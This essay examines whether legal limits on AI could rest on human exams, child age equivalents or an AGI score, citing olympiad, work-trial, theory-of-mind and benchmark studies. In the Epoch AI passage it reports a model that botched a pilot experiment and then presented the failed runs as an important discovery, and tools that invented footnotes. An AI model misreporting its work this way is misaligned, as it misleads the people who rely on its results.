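GPT-4 is long obsolete, and exams now have the opposite problem because the best systems get everything right. The International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest well-known exam for school students, has six problems over two days, worth seven points each. AFP reported in July 2026, in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100 percent on that year's problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

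A perfect score puts a system level with the top 1 percent of contestants but can't put it above them. If a law banned AI that outscored every human contestant, no system could break it in a year when a contestant got a perfect score. A law banning AI that equaled the best contestants would treat all systems with perfect scores alike, as would a limit set at the ceiling of an IQ test.

Those systems could differ a lot. A system that solves 90 percent of olympiad problems in the long run has a 53 percent chance (0.9 to the sixth power) of solving all six in a given year. A system that solves 99.9 percent has a 99 percent chance. So the two would both get perfect scores more than half the time, even though one fails a hundred times as often as the other. The score also wouldn't show whether either system could prove theorems that professional mathematicians have failed to prove for decades.

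Licensing exams distinguish even less well among top performers, because their writers care mostly about separating bare passes from near misses. Martínez estimates that a bar exam score of 370 is at the 99th percentile of first-time candidates, which leaves only 30 points to distinguish among everyone above that level. The same problem appeared early in medicine, where Microsoft researchers reported in the month of GPT-4's release that the model had beaten the passing score on US medical licensing questions by more than 20 points.

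People who want to tell current models apart have therefore largely replaced exam questions with long pieces of professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a benchmark from November that covers law, finance, biology and eight other fields. The best model scores 12 percent, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But no licensing board has set a passing score on the benchmark, so a limit of, say, 50 percent would lack the link to human professionals that made exams attractive.

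### Do exam scores predict work?

People doubted the bar exam before language models existed. Martínez points out that it covers general legal principles, not the law of any particular state, and that practicing lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. Candidates also have little reason to aim for more than a pass, so a high percentile is less impressive than on a law school admission exam. Models raise a further problem, separate from contamination, because people take the exam without books, while a model has absorbed a large part of a law library during training. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that a passing score is unsurprising for this reason and doesn't make a machine competent to practice law.

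The best evidence comes from researchers who gave models actual jobs to do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, started with a small trial in February 2026, after GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that the researcher Anson Ho gave leading AI tools three tasks from his own work, and all three attempts failed. One attempt produced a good-looking web page for an economic model, but the model's forecasts were wrong. Another produced an article that Ho preferred to rewrite from scratch, even after giving the AI about forty comments. The third task was to move a finished article to another website, which takes Ho about two hours, but the AI made up the footnotes.

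Epoch AI then turned the idea into a regular evaluation. For the first round, in October, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task, without human help. The graders used the standards they apply to their own staff, broken into a list of requirements. Epoch AI would be content to automate a task only if a model met all of them.

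The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the other models' abilities.

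In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones from both companies. None met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have helped much.

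The two leaders are 17 points apart here but roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Under a limit stated in points on that index, they would have counted as equals. Some of the gap may be luck, because there were so few tasks. The index is still of some use as a guide to work, since in October the open-weight models, which score lower on it, struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the leaders handled best.

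Epoch AI is also a single small employer with exacting tastes. Its graders were judging attempts at their own jobs, and a new employee's first draft would probably need revisions too. However, a broader test produced similar results. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, together worth $144,000, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and count it only if it is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Models had long since passed the bar exam, but the best agent met this standard on only 2.5 percent of the projects at first and 16.1 percent eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

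The failures may not last. Hong and colleagues dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its daily work.

### Where AI does outperform professionals

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 gives a very different impression. Its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated medical cases. Before settling on a diagnosis, they had to ask questions and order tests to get facts that a written exam would provide at the start. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

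The hard cases are somewhat unfair to the physicians, since a generalist would normally consult a specialist on them. The emergency cases are a better comparison, and the AI still leads by 33 points on those. This result is much stronger evidence of professional ability than a licensing exam score, because deciding what to ask is a large part of a doctor's skill.

The results from Microsoft and Epoch AI are compatible, because diagnosis in a simulation is a more clear-cut task than most office work. Each simulated case has one correct answer, and its designers made sure that the right questions would lead to it. By contrast, nobody tells a researcher at Epoch AI whether an experiment was worth running. Hong and colleagues also found this difference in their own tasks, where models did better at coding and data analysis than at anything that required judgment. Benchmark makers favor clear-cut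 tasks because they want to grade answers automatically and often, as Epoch AI notes, and exam writers favor them for much the same reason.

For a lawmaker, this means "better than a professional" has no single meaning, even within one profession. Even if a system is far better than doctors at diagnosing diseases, that doesn't show whether it could run a ward.

### What a license takes for granted

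Exams work fairly well for people because examiners can leave most things out. Almost anyone who can pass the bar exam can copy a document without inventing a footnote, or notice that a fifth of an experiment failed because of a wrong setting, so the exam doesn't test for either. Examiners can't assume the same of a model. The systems in Epoch AI's trials could write code and analyze data well, but they invented a footnote while copying a document and didn't notice that a fifth of an experiment had failed.

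States don't rely on the exam alone, either. Most require lawyers to have a law degree and pass a character check, and new doctors spend years working under supervision. Teachers and employers have watched these people for a long time, whereas a new AI model may reach the public within weeks of its developer finishing it.

A license also makes its holder accountable. A lawyer who ruins a client's case can lose the right to practice and may have to pay damages, which gives lawyers a reason to check their work. A model can't be penalized in this way. Its developer or the lawyer who relied on it may be liable, but the model's exam tested neither of them. A flaw in a popular model can also affect millions of conversations in a single week, far more than the few dozen clients a careless lawyer might harm before someone complains.

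An evaluator could try to make up for this by separately testing the things that examiners take for granted in people. No one has listed these things, because no one has needed to. A list would have to cover the invented footnotes and the mistaken experiment, but Epoch AI discovered both only by giving the models real work.

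## Tests that give an age equivalent

We assume a lot about someone who holds a license, and we assume even more about an AI model when we say it has the mind of a nine-year-old. Most people know roughly what nine-year-olds can and can't do, so they will take the claim to describe all the model's abilities, although it usually rests on a single test. Lawmakers might still want to use an age as a limit, because voters would understand "no smarter than a twelve-year-old" without explanation.

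### The popcorn bag

The best-known claims of this kind concern theory of mind, the ability to track what other people know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief tasks, in which the child has to realize that someone else is mistaken. Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave language models such tasks in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023).

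One task describes a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. The model then has to complete one sentence about what Sam will see if she opens the bag (popcorn) and another about what she believes is in it before she looks (chocolate). A model that gets both right has kept the facts separate from Sam's mistaken belief. In the other kind of task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and the model has to predict where John will look for it.

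Kosinski had assistants write 20 new tasks of each kind so that models could not just recall published ones. Each task had a reversed version, with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model had to get all six answers right to solve a task. The best model, GPT-3.5 (also called davinci-003), solved 93 percent, which Kosinski matched to the performance of nine-year-old children.

A model could do well on these tasks by assuming that the person in the story is always wrong. Kosinski later added control stories in which Sam's belief is true, because she looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or her cousin tells her what it contains. Each task then had eight stories and 16 answers, and a model had to get all 16 right to pass. The final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2024.

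| Version of the study | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 70%, age 7 | 93%, age 9 | not tested |
| March 2023 | 70%, age 6 | 90%, age 7 | 95%, no age given |
| Final version | 5%, below age 3 | 20%, below age 3 | 75%, age 6 |

The age equivalent of davinci-003 fell from nine years to below three in less than two years, although the model was the same. Rewording the tasks cut its score from 90 to 60 percent, and the control stories cut it to 20 percent. The age equivalent of davinci-002 changed even though its score stayed at 70 percent. That score was typical of seven-year-olds in February and of six-year-olds in Kosinski's March revision, presumably because he had changed the data on children. He used a single study of children in February and a meta-analysis of 178 studies in the final version.

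The final ages may also be too low because, as Kosinski notes, he scored the models more strictly than researchers usually score children. If a model gets each answer right 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get all 16 answers right in only about 19 percent of tasks (0.9 to the sixteenth power). It would rank below three-year-olds who had far fewer questions to answer. Real mistakes are not random, so this only illustrates how much the scoring rule matters.

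### Small changes to the story

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman made eight small changes to two of Kosinski's original stories. In one, the bag was made of clear plastic, but GPT-3.5 gave a 95 percent probability that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. It gave 98 percent when Sam couldn't read, and 87 percent when she had filled the bag and written the false label herself. In the cat story, it gave a 99 percent probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it to the box.

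In the clear-plastic story, GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam, delighted with her find, loved eating popcorn. An extra space before one sentence of the prompt changed the most likely answer to chocolate.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplication questions correctly but fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers rather than learned to multiply. Kosinski replied that a few failures on two of his 40 tasks don't show how often a model fails, and that a model might fail the clear-plastic story only because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for the second point. Models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what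 is in it. That may excuse the failures, but it also means that the scores depend partly on what models know about transparent materials.

Adults find the altered stories harder than Ullman expected. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) tested alterations of this kind on 757 people, who failed half of them. Failing one of these stories is therefore weak evidence that a model has no theory of mind, since by the same reasoning many adults would have none either.

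Kosinski's early results seemed to show either that the models had a theory of mind or that the standard tests did not measure it. Ullman thinks a test can be valid for children but not for machines. Children have encountered far less language than a model, and there are independent reasons to think they reason about other minds. This is the problem of measurement invariance again, and it affects any age equivalent because the ages come entirely from children's scores.

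### Newer models

Models have become much better at these tasks. Ullman's stories are public and may be in training data, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new ones based on the same principles. Models trained to reason before answering, such as GPT-5, handled the changes better. De Haan and colleagues think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, but doubt that they have acquired a new way of reasoning about minds. Similarly, in one experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was almost perfect at predicting where someone with a false belief would look, while GPT-4o often failed.

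The older model may also have been less capable than its successes suggested. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do were often inconsistent with the beliefs and desires it attributed to them.

The standard tasks can't distinguish a twelve-year-old from an adult, because children master them before twelve. In Kosinski's March data, seven-year-olds typically scored 90 percent. In Strachan and colleagues' main false-belief test, the adults and all the models scored at or near the maximum. Researchers therefore need harder tests for adults, and these can give the same model a different age. GPT-4 performed at the level of a six-year-old in Kosinski's final study. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on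 higher-order theory of mind tasks*, by Street, Siy and colleagues, reports that it reached adult level on questions about what one person thinks another person believes.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) studies whether models can influence beliefs through planning and action. On its harder false-belief tasks, the reported differences imply success rates of about 80 percent for GPT-5, 55 percent for people and 34 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

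### Visual tasks for children

Models look much younger on some visual tasks. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 picture questions that depend as little as possible on language. The tasks include following a line through a tangle and counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1 percent. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent; GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2 percent. The adults made no mistakes counting blocks, while Gemini 3 Pro was right about one time in five.

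To estimate age equivalents, Chen and colleagues gave a 20-question version to groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds. The age equivalents are rough because that gap is only a few questions and all the children came from a single school population. *KidVis* (2026), a similar benchmark, took its human baseline of about 95 percent from only three children, aged six and seven.

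By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, covering 30 subjects. So the model was at the level of a preschooler on one visual test and of a good college student on another. It could do well on MMMU by combining what it recognized in a picture with what it had learned from text, but that doesn't help much with counting hidden blocks.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) made a sounder comparison with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 from Colombia, Canada and Germany. GPT 5.3 answered every math question in the analysis correctly, so its age equivalent in math would be at the top of the scale or beyond it. On mental rotation, where the task was to tell a rotated copy of a shape from a mirror image, GPT 5.3 and all the other models scored close to chance. A child could get about the same score by guessing, so it gives almost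 no information about age.

Models have improved quickly at other picture puzzles in 2026, so the best current ones would probably do better on these tests. If they match twelve-year-olds, their visual age could rise by many years within months, while their math age stays at the ceiling.

### Why psychologists distrust age equivalents

Age equivalents have problems even when the test taker is a child. In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone pointed out that people were using "mental age" in two ways. It could mean the age at which the average child gets a certain score, or the average age of the children who get that score. The two usually differ because some younger children do well and some older children do badly.

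Suppose a test is given to children with an average age of eight, and scores rise steadily with age with a correlation of 0.8. The two mental ages are then related by

second age = 8 + 0.8² × (first age − 8)

A score that corresponds to a mental age of 12 under the first definition corresponds to about 10.6 under the second. A law with a limit of 11 would ban a model with this score under the first definition and allow it under the second.

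Thurstone's main objection concerned adults, whose average scores no longer rise with age. If 16-year-olds and 40-year-olds have the same average score, that score has a mental age of both 16 and 40. He recommended dropping mental ages and using percentiles to compare children with others of their own age.

Test publishers give similar warnings today. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* advises against using these scores to diagnose or place children. Vocabulary, for example, grows faster in young children, so one more right answer corresponds to fewer months of growth at age five than at age twelve. Brookes Publishing's *TILLS Frequently Asked Question* mentions clinical tests on which one or two points can change an age equivalent by a year or more. It adds that ordinary American students in seventh or eighth grade, who are mostly 12 to 14, can have grade equivalents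 from about fifth to tenth grade. Some ordinary twelve-year-olds would therefore exceed a limit set at a twelve-year-old's ability.

Two children can also get the same score while making different mistakes. In an example from SUNY Cortland, a sixth grader does well on a sixth-grade test and gets a grade equivalent of 9.3, which means the third month of ninth grade. The child has not taken the ninth-grade test and may know none of the ninth-grade material.

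AI models can make stranger mistakes. Strachan and colleagues gave them stories in which someone unknowingly says something hurtful, such as calling a friend's new curtains horrible, and asked whether the speaker knew that the curtains were new. The right answer was always no. Llama 2 did better than people, while GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't say. When the researchers asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, GPT-4 was always right. They also wrote stories in which the speaker probably did know, but Llama 2 responded to these much as it did to neutral ones. Its high score on the original test seems to have come largely from a tendency to assume that the speaker didn't know. An age scale based on that test would have rated Llama 2 as more mature than GPT-4.

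There is some evidence that age equivalents have some meaning for models. In Tan and colleagues' study, the smallest models made mistakes on math, sentence understanding and theory of mind that resembled those of less able children, who were often younger. Larger models' answers were more like those of more able children. But this pattern did not hold for vocabulary or pattern puzzles. Compared with children, models were also relatively better at fractions and worse at addition.

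### A limit of twelve years

Suppose a law banned AI systems with more ability than a typical twelve-year-old, and a regulator tested a model that is better than most adults at math but worse than a six-year-old at counting stacked blocks. If the law bans any system that exceeds a twelve-year-old at anything, the model is illegal, but the same rule would ban a pocket calculator because it is better at arithmetic. If a system has to exceed a twelve-year-old at everything to be illegal, the model stays legal until it can count blocks better than a twelve-year-old.

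Averaging the ages would avoid both extremes but produce odd results. Suppose a model has an age of 16, the top of the scale, in math and vocabulary and 5 in counting blocks and rotating shapes. Its average is 10.5, so it is legal. If the next version reaches age 9 on the two visual tasks, the average rises to 12.5 and the model becomes illegal. If the developer instead improves its math from the level of a good high school student to that of a research mathematician, a far more important advance, the average stays at 10.5 and the model remains legal.

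Lawmakers could instead apply the limit only to abilities that worry them. Theory of mind might be one, because a system that understands what people believe may be better at deceiving them. But a limit of age twelve on the standard false-belief tasks would be the same as a limit at adult level, which models like GPT-5 already reach. It would probably ban most of the chatbots people use for ordinary work. Hacking and designing pathogens have no norms for twelve-year-olds, since nobody tests children on them.

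A model that matched a twelve-year-old on every available test could still be much more dangerous than a child, because an age equivalent doesn't measure speed, stamina, supervision or how many copies can work together. Adults are rarely afraid of what a twelve-year-old might do, partly because a child works slowly, gets tired and has parents and teachers nearby. A company could run thousands of copies of the model day and night, and the copies could share what they found.

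## A score for general intelligence based on human abilities

In October 2025, 33 researchers proposed a scale that compares AI with an adult instead of a child and covers ten abilities instead of one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. A system's AGI score runs from 0 to 100 percent, and 100 percent counts as AGI. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, who later argued against a permanent ban by a single country.

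The one-sentence definition is nearly as vague as the ones in the bills. The appendices would be more useful to a lawmaker because they list the tasks a system has to perform and, for many of them, how well it must do them.

### Where the ten abilities come from

The list is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading model of human mental abilities, which psychologists built from about a century of factor analysis. The theory has three levels, and the lowest consists of narrow abilities, such as memory span, which is how long a string of items someone can repeat. Related narrow abilities form broad ones, such as working memory, and the general factor is at the top. One standard version has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as touch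 and regrouped the rest into ten categories, each worth ten points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the causes of the Thirty Years' War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Math | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete Raven's matrices | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
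| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Compare two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The theory groups abilities by how they correlate in people. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four of its broad abilities to AI models' scores and failed. This matters less here than it would for an IQ, because Hendrycks and colleagues mainly use the theory as a checklist of what people can do, and a checklist can be complete even if its abilities correlate differently in AI models.

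Ten of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4 came from adding sight and hearing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, because they kept nothing from one session to the next.

These scores are old. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only the same two models, and GPT-5 now ranks 71st of 242 models on a general capability index, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. In Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, one of the 33 researchers, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He wrote in a later note on the essay that newer models had made him more confident.

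### Who is the well-educated adult?

The standard varies from test to test. On the speed tests, a system has to match the average well-educated adult. On Raven's matrices, it gets half the points for beating the median person and all of them for reaching the 90th percentile. For full marks in science, it needs the top grade on American Advanced Placement exams in two subjects, and roughly four in five students who take such an exam get a lower grade. It can get three points for generating pictures and short videos (such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish), which no adult can do without tools.

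Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a college degree. Most college graduates would presumably score lower, so a law that banned AI systems at 100 percent would permit systems that were better than most graduates at most of the tested abilities.

Many of the points are also all-or-nothing. Four depend on how often a model makes things up when it answers SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the internet. The model must be below 5 percent to earn them, and Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 was above 30 percent. A successor that reduced this to 6 percent would gain none of the four points, but would gain them all if it reached 4 percent. If a model's score were just under a legal limit, that last small improvement could change its legal status,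 even though the much larger one before it had not.

### One zero and three results

To get a single number, Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which is the same as taking the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of ten scores out of 100. There are other ways to combine the scores s₁ to s₁₀:

arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

minimum = the lowest of the ten scores

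In an arithmetic mean, a high score on any ability can make up for a low score on another. A geometric mean penalizes unevenness, and a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum depends only on the weakest ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention a system that has an AGI score of 90 percent but no long-term memory storage, so it must have full marks on the other nine abilities. The table compares it with two other hypothetical systems.

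| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 on nine abilities, 0 on memory storage | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 100 on nine abilities, 10 on memory storage | 91 | 79 | 10 |
| C: 60 on all ten | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If a law banned systems that scored above 50, System A would be illegal under the arithmetic mean and legal under the other two methods. System B, which has very little long-term memory, would be illegal under both the arithmetic and geometric means. System C would be illegal under all three methods, although it is worse than A and B at nine of the ten abilities.

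The right method depends on what the limit is for. Using the minimum makes sense if a system is dangerous only when it has every ability on the list, but a system that can't tell two rhythms apart may still be good at breaking into computers. With an arithmetic mean, the missing sense of rhythm lowers the score by one point, which seems closer to its importance, but a complete lack of memory lowers it by only ten.

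### A proposal to replace the average

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average lets exceptional skill in one area hide a complete failure in another. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

score(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls further, it approaches the minimum. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1.

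This cuts GPT-5's score from 58 to 24 percent and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. (Hendrycks and colleagues later revised GPT-5's original AGI score from 58 to 57.) With a limit of 50, GPT-5 would be illegal under the original method but well within the limit under Fourati's. His measure gives the three systems in the table about 38, 77 and 60, so System A would become legal.

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. One of the model's scores is zero, which would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with one-millionth of full marks. Using one-thousandth instead would give a geometric mean of 31, and using one-billionth would give 8. His overall score depends much less on this choice, and leaving the zero in place would lower it only from 24 to about 22.

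He also sees support for his measure in ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Versions of GPT-5 solved between 10 and 18 percent of them, which is much closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human-level ability measure different things. The best ARC-AGI-2 score is now 96 percent, according to Epoch AI, while a system with a zero on any of the ten abilities can score no more than about 38 on Fourati's scale. If any of the top puzzle solvers still lacked long-term memory, its scores on the two tests would be far apart.

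The same choice of method arises within each ability. GPT-5's 70 percent for reasoning is an average of five parts, including a zero for adapting to rules that change without warning. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean would lower the score to 19 percent if the parts keep their different weights and to 5 percent if they count equally.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind proposed a different approach in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also lists ten abilities but doesn't combine them. Each system gets a profile showing the percentage of people it outperforms on each ability. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least a high school education, doing the same tasks as the AI under the same conditions and with the same tools.

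This would fix a weakness in the AGI score, whose cutoffs come from many sources. Burnell and colleagues think earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. Their own framework calls for a proper norm group, but the profiles they published are for imaginary systems. They found large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a public contest to build the missing tests.

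The two lists of abilities treat speed differently, which would matter in court. Speed is worth ten points of the AGI score, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. GPT-5 lost seven of the ten points for speed. If the law limited the AGI score, a developer could make a legal model illegal by moving it to faster computers.

With a profile, lawmakers must still decide how to combine the ten results. They could ban any system that beats the median person at all ten abilities, which resembles judging a system by its lowest score. If the ten scores follow normal curves and each pair correlates at 0.5, roughly as people's test results do, only one person in 11 is above the median on all of them. A system could therefore be more versatile than 90 percent of people and still be legal.

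### What a legislature would gain

The AGI score still specifies which tasks count and which people to compare a system with, both of which the bills leave open. A company could look up most of the tasks and many of the passing marks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates several definitions of AGI and scores this type highly for naming a precise comparison group. It finds one important gap, which is that this type of definition doesn't specify whether a system has to show an ability on its own initiative or only when someone prompts it.

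The score also measures progress below human level. A legislature that wanted to stop AI development before AGI could set the limit at 80 percent, for example, and developers could see how close they were getting.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of publishing a fixed exam, and they expect people to grade systems themselves with the best tests available at the time. Different graders can therefore reach different totals, and readers can decide whether a grader's judgment seems reasonable. Without a fixed exam, the definition is harder to game and slower to go out of date, and graders can rephrase questions that a model may have memorized. In a criminal case, however, the defense would hire its own grader. A law would need to appoint one official grader and fix the tests for a set period, which would bring back some of the problems that Hendrycks and colleagues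 were trying to avoid.

### Weights

Weighting all abilities equally is as much a choice as any other weighting. If math and reading/writing counted double, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 64. If memory storage and speed counted double instead, it would fall to 50. The choice of weights would therefore determine whether a legal limit of 60 banned the model.

The weights within the abilities are harder to defend in a law about dangerous AI. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly or judging which of two piano notes is higher. A model that went from very poor to excellent at planning would gain less than one that learned to transcribe speech over background noise.

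Hendrycks and colleagues weight each ability equally, partly because nobody knows how much each one matters in AI, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. In people, reasoning on new problems strongly predicts other abilities, which might justify giving it extra weight, but they note that this may not hold for machines. Equal weights are sensible for researchers who publish the score for each ability alongside the total. A legislature would need a better reason for its weights, because the total could determine whether someone goes to prison.

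### Nothing above 100 percent

GPT-5 has the full ten points for math on the AGI score, so no later model can do better on that part of the scale. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems meant to challenge professional mathematicians, GPT-5 scored 22 percent and the top model now scores 100 percent, according to Epoch AI. The AGI score doesn't reflect this difference because it gives both models ten points for math.

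Like an IQ scale, the total score has a ceiling, but a much lower one. A system slightly better than a well-educated adult at everything would score 100 percent, and so would one that surpassed all of humanity.

Hendrycks and colleagues never meant the scale to separate such systems, since their definition concerns human-level AI. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, but they give no tests or cutoffs for it. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to rely on the kind of wording the bills already have.

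An older Google DeepMind scheme goes somewhat higher. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes its levels as running from beating 50 percent of skilled people, to beating 90 percent, to beating everyone. Skilled people are a stricter comparison group than educated adults in general, but the scheme's top level is also a single category.

### Staying legal by staying forgetful

A developer could exploit the scoring by leaving one ability out of a system. Under a geometric mean or a minimum, any system with no long-term memory storage scores zero, so it is legal at every limit. Even under the ordinary average, its score can't exceed 90, so it would never reach a limit of 95.

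Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest part, and they expect a system with amnesia to be severely limited, whatever its total score. If they are right, a developer who stays within the legal limit by leaving out memory will have a less capable product, and the law will have achieved some of its purpose.

But Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how developers work around such weaknesses. A model without long-term memory can reread a long record of earlier work each time, and a model that misremembers facts can search for them. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them inefficient and unreliable over days or weeks. The workarounds may still be good enough for many purposes, as when GPT-6 Astra played puzzle games using notes it had written for itself.

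The result then depends on the rules of the test. For the memory tasks, graders have to start a new session and switch off external tools such as internet search. A developer would argue that a file of saved notes is an external tool, while a prosecutor would call it part of the product. If the notes gave GPT-5 full marks for memory storage, its average would rise from 57 to 67 and its geometric mean from 0 to 61. Burnell and colleagues would side with the prosecutor, because they want evaluators to test the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

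Some of the most dangerous systems might not have a high AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "pandemic AI", which can create new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure. They point out that such systems could arrive before AGI. None of the 100 points is for designing pathogens or attacking computer networks, so a system could become much better at either without getting closer to a legal limit based on the score.

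## Laws that already attach consequences to a person's test score

In the United States, test scores help decide whether a state may execute a murderer and whether the armed forces may accept a recruit. One Connecticut city once used them to decide which police applicants to interview. Psychologists designed these tests for people, so most of the doubts about giving an IQ test to a machine don't apply. The legal limits still caused problems, and a limit for AI would probably run into the same kinds of problems.

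### A cutoff of 70

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment forbids executing people with intellectual disabilities. It left the states to decide who has such a disability. Under Alabama's definition, which the lower courts applied in the Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), prisoners must prove that they have an IQ of 70 or below, that they have serious trouble with the skills of everyday life (a deficit in adaptive behavior), and that both problems appeared before they turned 18. An IQ of 70 is two standard deviations below the mean, and about 2.3 percent of people score lower.

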